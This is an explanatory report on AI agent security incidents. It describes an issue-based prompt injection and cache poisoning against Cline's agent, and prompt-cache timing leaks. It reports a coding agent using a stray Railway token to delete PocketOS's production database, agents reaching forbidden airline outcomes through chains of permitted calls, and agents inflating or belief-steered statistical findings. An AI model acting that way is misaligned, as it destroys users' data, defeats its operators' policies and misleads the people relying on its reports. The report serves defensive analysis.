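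Permission to write to the cache came from a separate token. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that the service used to issue a token that could read and write the cache, regardless of which event had started the job. Cline's developers had restricted the token for their code, but the restriction didn't cover the cache.

Another job built and published a test version of Cline every night. It loaded libraries from the cache and held the publishing credentials. If an attacker's program in the agent's job replaced the saved libraries with altered copies, the nightly job would load them as usual and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials. GitHub calls this technique cache poisoning.

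The job that published regular releases didn't use the cache, but this gave Cline's users little protection, because anyone with the nightly credentials could also publish regular releases to all of them. Two online stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, distribute Cline's extension for code editors. Both tie a publishing token to the publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and regular extensions under the same publisher identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and regular releases of its command-line program.

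In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent had permission to read code, write to issues and change a cache, but its authority extended to the computers of everyone who installed Cline. The danger came from the cache that the agent's job shared with the nightly job. A reviewer could easily have approved each job separately, because the agent's job couldn't change any code and the nightly job never read anything that strangers had written.

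### From the report to the release

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, but Cline's developers didn't answer, so he published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent's job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline on npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the message. Cline replied on February 11 that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that an audit had found no unauthorized releases up to February 9. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked its work on npm's token management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear there.

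At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. According to *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes and that it was downloaded about 4,000 times.

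The unauthorized version also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's computer. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and the incident did not affect the extensions for code editors. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads reached computers in use.

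Security researchers disagreed about how serious the incident was. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the release neither installed nor started that service, and thought the incident was more like a prank. Plate's account fits the modified package better, since its only addition was a command to install OpenClaw.

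The official advisory rates the severity as low. That fairly describes what this release did to people's computers, but it understates the access that made the release possible. Someone with the same token could have published a program that stole passwords.

### What is known about the theft

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The cache is the most likely route. Khan noticed that Cline's nightly jobs had failed several times between January 31 and February 3, in a way typical of a tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. He concluded that someone had poisoned Cline's cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had entered through the agent.

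*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports, based on a public archive of GitHub activity, that an unknown account opened an issue containing a prompt injection on January 28, 12 days before Khan published anything. The wording resembled that of Khan's tests, which he had run on a copy of Cline's project that was publicly visible at the time. Khan denies that the account was his.

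Bargury states with high confidence that the account's owner stole the credentials through the cache and later published the unauthorized version. His evidence for the injected issue is strong, but he had to infer the link from that issue to the stolen token, because the account's owner had deleted the programs the issue used and Bargury couldn't recover them. The Hacker News wrote that the sequence Khan described was "exactly what happened", which the evidence doesn't establish. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* more cautiously lists the route as "reportedly" exploited.

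If Bargury is right, Cline's developers could have prevented the theft by acting on Khan's report in the four weeks after he sent it. Keeping the flaw confidential until February 9 would also have protected nobody, since someone had already found it.

### Which changes would have broken the chain

The Cline agent could run any program and only its credentials were narrow, unlike the Slack agent, whose narrow tool had an unexpected side effect. The case shows that narrow credentials may not contain an agent with broad tools if its job can write to something that a more trusted job will run. The case is weaker evidence about agents whose tools are also narrow.

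Khan made three recommendations to Cline, each of which would have broken the chain at a different point.

He advised limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needed, with no tools for running shell commands or writing and editing files. This applies the ordinary principle of least privilege to tools as well as credentials. Under these limits, a malicious issue could still have misled the agent into posting a bad reply, but the attacker could not have run a program in the job and so could not have altered the cache.

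Khan also advised against using a cache in any job that holds publishing credentials, because the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. Without a cache, the nightly job would not have loaded whatever the attacker left there. This precaution protects the credentials even if an attacker gets into another job on the default branch, including one that doesn't use AI.

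He also suggested publishing nightly versions under a separate identity and package name, with credentials that work only for that package. An attacker could still have stolen those credentials and used them to harm people who test nightly versions, but not to publish a regular release.

Cline removed the agent's job and its automated reviews of proposed changes, and it stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also changed how it publishes on npm. GitHub now confirms the identity of the job that publishes a release, and npm accepts a short-lived credential instead of a permanent token. Likhith and Plate both found that Cline had been using this method before the incident. Plate infers that Cline had also left the older method on, so the permanent token still worked and the safer method gave little protection until Cline turned the older one off.

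Short-lived credentials don't protect a release if the attacker's code runs inside the publishing job. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* describes an attack on TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. The steps it recounts involved no AI agent. Someone proposed a code change, which started an automated check that wrote altered files to the shared cache. A release job later loaded them. Within six minutes, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages were on npm, all signed with the project's publishing identity.

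Since June 26, 2026, GitHub has given a job on the default branch only read access to the cache if someone without write access to the project can trigger the event that starts the job. GitHub says this applies least privilege to the cache. Anyone can open an issue, so the new rule would cover Cline's agent. The agent could still load files from the cache, but an attacker who controlled the agent could not replace them.

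The rule depends on who can start a job, so jobs that run on a schedule or start when a developer adds code keep full access to the cache. If an agent sorts the day's new issues every evening instead of handling each one as it arrives, GitHub will treat its job as trusted, even though it reads the same text from strangers. Developers of such agents still need to follow Khan's advice.

### Response times that reveal other people's text

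Outsiders with read-only access to a cache can't alter it, but they may still learn what other people have put there. This risk applies to prompt caching, which many language model services use to save time and money. After a service processes a long prompt, it stores some of the results. If a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, the service reuses them and answers sooner. An agent adds to this cache whenever it calls the model, even if it has no tools.

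If all customers share one cache, a fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested how often this happened. A victim account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an attacker account then sent one whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared how long the service took to begin answering the attacker's prompt with how long it took for entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if it was extremely unlikely to be chance.

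In September and October 2024, they tested 17 providers and detected caching at eight. At seven of those, unrelated customers shared a cache:

- Azure
- Deep Infra
- Fireworks
- Lepton
- OpenAI
- Perplexity
- Replicate

At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for searching, while its chat model shared a cache only within each customer's organization. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also kept its cache within organizations, and both companies had documented this. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation.

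The other nine providers may still have used caching. DeepSeek, for example, openly used a prompt cache that the timing test couldn't detect. The researchers used the service's own reports of cached text to confirm that it kept each user's cache separate.

An attacker has to guess the beginning of a prompt exactly, which limits what this leak can reveal. It is most useful for checking whether someone has submitted a text the attacker already has, such as a leaked contract or a competitor's confidential instructions to its chatbot. In principle, an attacker could recover an unknown prompt by testing possible next words one at a time. Gu and colleagues tried this and failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional match. Each test also put the attacker's own guess into the cache, where it could produce a misleading match later.

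### When many customers share one credential

Later audits found that an intermediary can undo the separation a provider keeps between its customers. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its customers access to many providers' models through one account. It forwards their requests with its own credentials, so they all appear to the provider to come from one customer.

In November and December 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks for cache sharing between accounts (*CacheProbe*, 2026). He found none when two accounts contacted a provider directly, but found it at all three providers when the accounts went through OpenRouter. The reported hit rate between accounts was 100% at Groq and 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied their own credentials for the provider. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged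 the report and asked for access to his code, but didn't respond after he gave it.

Fahey didn't always need to measure time, because some services tell customers how much of each prompt came from the cache. Cached text is cheaper, so this figure helps customers check their bills, but it also gives an attacker a much clearer signal than a slightly faster answer does.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five open-source gateways, programs that a company can run to provide a service like OpenRouter's. None of the gateways gave each customer a separate credential by default. The researchers created two customers on each gateway, connected both through one credential, and tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In all ten combinations of gateway and provider, one customer could tell that the other had sent a particular text.

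They also examined the 28 eligible models among OpenRouter's most used in the week ending August 1, 2026. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models, which handled about a third of the text processed by all 28. One model showed no sharing on the route they tested. The results for 11 were inconclusive and they didn't test the other four, so the findings don't show that the remaining 16 are safe.

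Coding agents make these tests easier. Services usually cache only prompts above a minimum length, often about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). An agent's prompt typically begins with long standard instructions and descriptions of its tools, followed by the user's request. Sun and colleagues collected 17 public openings of this kind from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy the public opening and then test guesses about the private text that follows.

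They also went further than Gu and colleagues in recovering unknown text. On one commercial route, they identified eight words in a row that a test account had sent, with only four possible words at each position, all known to them in advance. This shows that step-by-step recovery can work on a real service, but recovering an ordinary sentence would be far harder.

### Separate caches and disguised hits

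As a possible defense, Gu and colleagues suggested keeping the shared cache but delaying answers that use it, so that they take as long as any others. The provider would still save computing power, but customers would no longer get faster answers.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, showed that delaying an answer isn't enough to hide that the server skipped work on it. When a server skips work for one request, it starts sooner on all the requests waiting behind it. An attacker can send several small requests around a test prompt and time them. If the server skipped work on the test prompt, the requests behind it finish early, even if the provider delays the test prompt's answer.

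The researchers tested this on a server running vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, as it handled a replay of real traffic at up to half its capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single test almost always showed whether the text was in the cache. The probability of a "cached" result was at least 0.98 higher when the text was cached than when it wasn't. The method works less well on a busy server because other customers' requests arrive between the attacker's. When a service spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches, one test covers only the server it reaches. Random delays also made the test less reliable, but they had to be at least about ten times as long as the time the cache saved to hide most of the signal.

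Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for customers who don't trust each other. For this to work, a gateway has to pass on each customer's identity, because the provider can't tell them apart otherwise. Sun and colleagues found that in a chain of two gateways, the outer one kept customers separate, but the inner one replaced their identities with its own, so they shared a cache again.

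Separating caches needn't cost much, because many customers of the same coding agent send prompts that begin with the same public text, which is worth sharing and reveals little. Sun and colleagues estimate that costs would rise by 1.7% to 2.5% if a provider shared only that text and separated everything after it. Until gateways do this, a company whose agents handle confidential text can use its own credentials with the provider. Its employees may still share a cache, so Gu and colleagues suggest separate organizations for groups of staff who shouldn't see each other's information.

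## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. The agent used a powerful credential it had found in an ordinary file, whereas Cline's agent could reach the publishing credentials only through a shared cache.

### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.

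PocketOS rented its volumes from a hosting company called Railway. The agent looked for a credential that would let it delete one, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single delete request.

The volume held the production data. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

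When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether production used the same volume. Crane called the reply a confession. The reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may produce one that is plausible but untrue.

The agent also wrote that it had broken its rules. It quoted a general rule against guessing and a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. The second rule covered only commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane quotes no rule about deleting volumes.

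### Whose credential it was

Both companies with first-hand knowledge say the credential the agent found was a Railway token. Crane wrote that he had created it to add and remove custom web domains. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Secondary accounts disagree on this point, and Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent found a key for AWS.

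Other details changed in the retelling. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is Anysphere's product. Mallett also reported a 30-hour outage, but Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their records.

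### Four separate failures

The first failure was that the agent could read a credential its task didn't require. It could open files and run commands on the developer's machine, so it could use any secret in a file it could open. A list of its tools would have shown a file reader and a command line, but nothing to suggest that it could delete a database at Railway. Deleting the token once the domains were set up would have removed the danger.

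The token could also do far more than its purpose required. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

Each was partly right. Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for a single workspace and for a single environment within a project, so Crane could have limited where the token worked. But he couldn't have limited it to managing domains, because neither type restricts what a token can do there. If the domains belonged to the production service, even the narrowest suitable token would have covered production. Months later, a customer asked for a read-only token to give an agent (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway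 through AI Agents*), and the accepted answer was that Railway had none.

The third failure was that Railway carried out the deletion immediately. Its dashboard, the website where people manage their services, required confirmation before deleting a volume and kept the deleted volume for 48 hours. Railway's API, which handled requests from programs, had neither protection.

Another customer had already discovered this difference on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described deleting the wrong production volume with the same kind of request while trying to resolve a storage conflict. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's staff therefore knew about the gap eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and it was dangerous for people as well as agents.

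Finally, once the volume was deleted, the customer could no longer restore the backups. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane took this to mean that the backups were stored inside the volume. Abdelwahab described a cascading delete, like one that removes an order's items along with the order, and said it made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

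Only the loss of the backups was strictly a side effect. The agent asked Railway to delete a volume, and Railway did so, but the agent was wrong about which data the volume held.

| Failure | Would a narrower tool list have helped? | More direct remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent found a token outside its task | Yes, if the list left out the command line or restricted which files the agent could read | Keep such tokens off the machine where the agent runs |
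| The token could delete volumes | No | A token that can only manage domains |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | No | A delay, or approval by a person |
| The backups went with the volume | No | A copy that the same token can't delete |

Without a command line or some other way to send web requests, the agent couldn't have used the token even after reading it. But removing the command line would heavily restrict a coding agent, which needs to run programs to test its work. Leaving Railway's own tools off the list would have made no difference, since the agent didn't use them.

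The same point applies to Railway's claim about its MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. Abdelwahab says the fixed set means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue", but that can be true only if the agent has no other route to Railway. An agent that also has a command line and can read an old token from a file can bypass the MCP server, as the agent in this incident bypassed the dashboard's protections.

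### What Railway recovered and changed

Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, even for customers who haven't set up backups, but it didn't say whether the data came from one of these. PocketOS was lucky, because only Railway could recover the data, and for more than a day Railway couldn't promise that it would.

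Railway's main change, recorded in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, was to wait 48 hours before finalizing volume deletions made through the API, as it already did for those made through the dashboard. It now also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab said the company would review how it presents the choice of tokens.

Crane had asked for something stronger, a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his examples was typing the volume's name, which an agent could easily do. Approval by text message or email would be harder for an agent to get around, as long as it can't read the messages. But many customers use the API from automated scripts, which would stop working if each deletion had to wait for a person. A delay lets the scripts keep running and leaves time to undo a mistake.

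A 48-hour delay would have given PocketOS ample time, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It would help less with a volume that nobody checks for a week.

Even with the delay, the backups still depend on the volume. Railway's later guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It says that only exported copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project, and advises customers to practice restoring one. The guide suggests storing these copies in a separate Railway storage area or with another company. Another company is safer against this kind of accident because, according to Railway, an account token reaches every resource its owner can access.

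### Who accepted responsibility

Crane blamed both companies. He pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that he had paid for a leading model and written safety rules for it. He also argued that written instructions to a model can't enforce anything, so the services it calls have to set the limits. He called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with live data on its platform.

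Crane's case against Railway is strongest on the immediate deletion and the backups, since antjanlaban had lost data through the same kind of request without any sign of an agent. It is weaker on the token, because Railway offered narrower ones and PocketOS had left this one in a file where the agent could find it. Crane wrote that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. Another customer wrote in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, that anyone who didn't keep a production key "in a random file" should be fine.

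Railway accepted some of the blame. Abdelwahab acknowledged the missing delay and the confusing choice of tokens, but stressed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. By around the end of April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### The July 2026 case

A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5. Against Supabase's advice, the developer had connected the agent directly to a personal website's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure.

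The agent used Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases, to compare two versions of the site's design. For this comparison, Prisma needs a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds from a saved history of changes. The agent gave it the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the saved history was out of date and didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other sources.

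The developer gave the agent far more access to the live database than it needed, and a read-only role would have stopped Prisma from emptying the tables. But the deletion was also a side effect. The agent ran a command for comparing two designs, and the command emptied a database to make the comparison.

A rule that requires a person's approval for anything called "delete" would have caught the PocketOS request, but it could easily have missed a comparison. Antipov recommends requiring approval for commands that change a database's structure, and includes Prisma's among the examples. A delay like Railway's protects a deleted volume, so it wouldn't have helped here, where the volume was still in place but its tables had been emptied.

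### What incident collections can show

Several organizations collect reports of AI failures, but their entries are more useful for finding cases than for working out causes or frequencies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* links to three news reports about PocketOS and to Crane's original post. Software automatically classified the case under "lack of capability or robustness" and listed AI as the main cause. Counts of incidents by these categories would leave out the token, the missing delay and the backups.

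OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) comes from a monitor that automatically gathers news reports. Its summary, also written by AI, lists "significant data loss" and is dated April 27, the day Crane announced the recovery. The AI Incident Database covers the same event, so combining the two collections would count PocketOS twice.

Collections that rely on news reports also miss incidents that never become news. antjanlaban's deletion of a volume is described in a support forum, and a similar accident involving an agent could go unnoticed by the press. To estimate how often agents delete live data, a researcher would need to know how many agents have access to live data and delete nothing.

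## Forbidden results reached through permitted calls

An agent can also get around a rule using only permitted calls that do just what their descriptions say, with no trigger, link preview or shared cache involved. Together, the calls produce a result that the rule was meant to prevent. A company that checks each call separately will find nothing wrong.

### A flight change in two steps

τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra, puts AI agents to work in customer service for a simulated shop, airline and telecom company. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline run succeeds only if the database ends up with the right contents and the agent has told the customer everything required.

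The airline's policy forbids agents from changing the flights on a basic economy reservation. It lets them move any reservation, including basic economy, to another cabin as long as the flights stay the same. It also lets them change the flights on reservations in the other cabins.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. In the quoted reasoning, the model first noted that it couldn't change the flights. It then noted that the policy allowed cabin changes, and planned to upgrade the customer to economy or business and change the flights afterwards. The customer would pay more, but each step was within the policy.

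Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the same model describes an optional third step, in which the agent moves the customer back to a lower cabin after changing the flights. It also describes a second route, in which the agent cancels the reservation and books a new one for the dates the customer wants, reasoning that this isn't a "modification". The model found such routes at several stages of its development without being told to look for them. In some runs, its reasoning mentioned the customer's distress, for example after a death in the family.

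τ²-bench's answer key required a refusal, so these runs counted as failures. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The older Opus 4.1's score rose almost as much, from 63% to 77.9%. The corrections also fixed other faults, so the increases don't show how often either model used a loophole.

### Good service or evasion

In its announcement, Anthropic called the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution, though it added that clever ways around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other settings. Reward hacking means satisfying a rule or score in a way its author didn't intend. In the system card, however, Anthropic wrote that the behavior showed a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and that the policy was designed to prevent this outcome.

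The favorable reading is most convincing for the simple upgrade. The policy expressly allows the cabin change, and the customer pays for a better ticket that comes with the right to change flights. A helpful human employee might suggest the same thing. The reading is less convincing if the agent then moves the customer back to basic economy. If the airline refunds the fare difference, the customer has changed a basic economy ticket for free, and the ban has no effect. Because the airline is fictional, there is no way to check what it intended.

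Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly stated that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification. This suggests that the model had been following the text as written rather than trying to help the customer by any means. But a company can only add such wording for outcomes it has thought of. A developer who expected the original ban to produce refusals would have been wrong whichever explanation is correct.

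### The same clause with other models

Models other than Claude also found these routes. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, ran three models from other companies four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Cao judged that the policy left more than one defensible action in seven of the tasks. The table shows how often each model's result matched the answer key.

| Gap in the policy | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
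| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgrading the cabin, then changing flights (2 tasks) | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Cancelling, then rebooking (2 tasks) | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Other gaps (3 tasks) | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Tasks without a gap (43 tasks) | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, and Kimi was the most likely to refuse them. GPT-5 was the best of the three on ordinary tasks but had the lowest score on the seven disputed ones. Each model had 28 runs on those seven tasks, so the comparison is rough.

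The benchmark's maintainers revised all seven tasks for its next version, τ³-bench, but left the policy unchanged. In the two tasks about upgrading first, they allowed the agent to use the workaround in one and required it to refuse in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled both tasks and any later ones.

Cao also found two gaps in the shop's policy, but neither affected any runs because the shop's tools closed them. Once an agent modifies an order, the order is no longer "pending", and the tools reject any further change. An airline reservation keeps its status after a change, so an agent can keep changing it. The airline's policy warns that the software doesn't check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation, which leaves the agent as the only safeguard. The airline has both weaker tools and a more complicated policy, so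 Cao can't separate their effects.

### Two totals and one salary

Rules about data can fail in the same way. Suppose a company lets an agent look up salary totals but not individual salaries, and the tool refuses any group of fewer than ten people. The agent asks for the total for all 20 engineers and gets $1,605,000. It then asks for the total for the 19 engineers hired before this year and gets $1,510,000. The difference, $95,000, is the salary of Ana, the only engineer hired this year.

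An agent that can only request payroll totals for large groups can still reveal one person's salary by subtracting one total from another, even though neither total contains an individual salary. Statisticians call this differencing. It can happen without an attacker. If a manager asks how this year's hiring has affected the payroll, an agent might reasonably request the totals with and without the new hires and report the difference. If only one person was hired, that difference is their salary.

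The company could require any two groups to differ by at least two people. That would block the subtraction above, but four other totals would still reveal Ana's salary. Ben and Carla are two of her colleagues.

| Group | Total |
| --- | --- |
| The other 17 engineers | $1,360,000 |
| The 17, Ana and Ben | $1,535,000 |
| The 17, Ana and Carla | $1,525,000 |
| The 17, Ben and Carla | $1,510,000 |

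Any two of these groups differ by two people. Subtracting the first total from the others shows that Ana and Ben together earn $175,000, Ana and Carla $165,000, and Ben and Carla $150,000. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives $190,000, which is twice Ana's salary, so Ana earns $95,000. The same method shows that Ben earns $80,000 and Carla $70,000.

The company could keep adding rules about overlapping groups, or it could make the answers less exact.

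### How accurate answers reveal a database

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how inexact the answers have to be. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes their setting, in which a database holds a 0 or a 1 for each of n people, for example to record whether each has a certain disease. A query names a group and asks how many of its members have a 1. Each answer may be off by at most E.

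Suppose first that an attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker then searches for a list of zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within E. At least one such list exists, because the real database fits. Any list the attacker finds differs from the real database for at most 4E people.

The proof takes two steps:

1. Consider the group of people whose real value is 0. The true count for this group is 0, so the answer was at most E. The attacker's list fits that answer to within E, so it has at most 2E ones in this group, and each of them is an error.
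2. The same argument for the people whose real value is 1 gives at most 2E errors there.

With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 people right.

Nobody could ask that many questions, because 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a second result for realistic attackers. As *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) summarizes it, about n log² n queries are enough to reconstruct a database of n people to high accuracy if the errors stay below the order of √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, or 1% of the database, so answers with errors much smaller than 100 aren't safe if the system gives enough of them.

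*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) shows that the attack works in practice against Diffix, a query system that adds noise to its answers. In the accompanying simulations, a laptop solved each reconstruction problem in under four seconds.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* cautions that the theorem doesn't mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. It doesn't cover a system that answers only a few questions or adds much more noise. But an agent can send thousands of queries, so it may easily use up a limit that seems generous for a human analyst.

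### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a way to measure and limit what the answers reveal about any one person. It applies to systems that add random noise. Let M be such a system, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

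Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can affect the output. With ε = 0.5, no output is more than about 1.65 times as likely under one database as under the other. If an attacker starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to earn $95,000 or $70,000, seeing the output can make them at most 62% sure of either figure. This bound holds even if the attacker already knows everyone else's salary.

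A common method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the noise is the most that one person could change the answer, divided by ε. If the company counts no salary above $200,000 and ε is 0.5, the average size is $400,000.

Noise of $400,000 is a quarter of the 20 engineers' total pay, so the answer is nearly useless. For 20,000 employees who earn $1.6 billion between them, the same noise is 0.025% of the total, and few people would notice. Differential privacy therefore reduces the accuracy of statistics much more for small groups than for large ones.

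The noise also has to increase with the number of questions, because the values of ε add up. If the company allows a total of 1 and expects 100 questions, it can use 0.01 for each, and the average noise grows to $20 million. With better methods, the noise needs to grow only with about the square root of the number of answers, a rate that Dinur and Nissim had already found for a scheme of their own. Once the total is used up, the system has to stop answering.

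No design can avoid losing some accuracy. *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that answers accurate enough to let an attacker rebuild nine-tenths of a database clearly violate differential privacy.

A company that gives agents access through such a system has to decide which agents share an allowance. If ten agents each have an allowance of 1 and someone can combine their answers, the real limit is 10. The guarantee also covers only the noisy answers, so it gives no protection if one of the agents can run ordinary queries on the same table.

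### Choosing which result to report

An agent that can only run queries and write a report cannot change a record, but somebody may act on the report. Suppose a manager asks whether a new supplier delivers faster than the old one. The agent can compare the last month or the last year, include or leave out the holidays, and use the average or the slowest deliveries. Every query returns true figures, but the agent's choice of comparison may decide which supplier gets the contract. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has permission only to read, but its authority includes whatever the manager does because of the report.

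Several 2026 studies measured how agents make such choices when they analyze data. The studies examined the agents' reports but didn't test whether the reports changed anyone's decision.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from simulated trials of a job-support program that had no effect on any measured outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the program, and measured nine outcomes, such as employment and earnings, after 6 and 12 months. The researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let the agent choose the outcome, follow-up date and participants.

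A result counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. An agent that chose its analysis before looking at the data would therefore report a significant effect in about 5% of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54% of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

Testing all 18 measures once and reporting the best would produce a significant result in about 60% of trials, if the measures were independent. GPT-6-Luna's rate is too high to be explained this way, so it probably also tried different subgroups or statistical models. It also reported significant effects in 97% of 102 datasets from three published experiments in which the researchers had replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one.

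The researchers had asked for a compelling finding, so the agents did roughly what they were told. The request also encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. But many managers and researchers ask for results in similar words without realizing how weak the resulting evidence may be.

### Whether an agent can be steered to one side

More worryingly, an agent's report may depend on what it has been told to believe. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, four questions on which human researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All had the same data and were told to analyze it rigorously. Each agent fitted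 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

On all four questions, the two groups reached different conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between their estimates was 72% as large as the one an earlier study found between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes.

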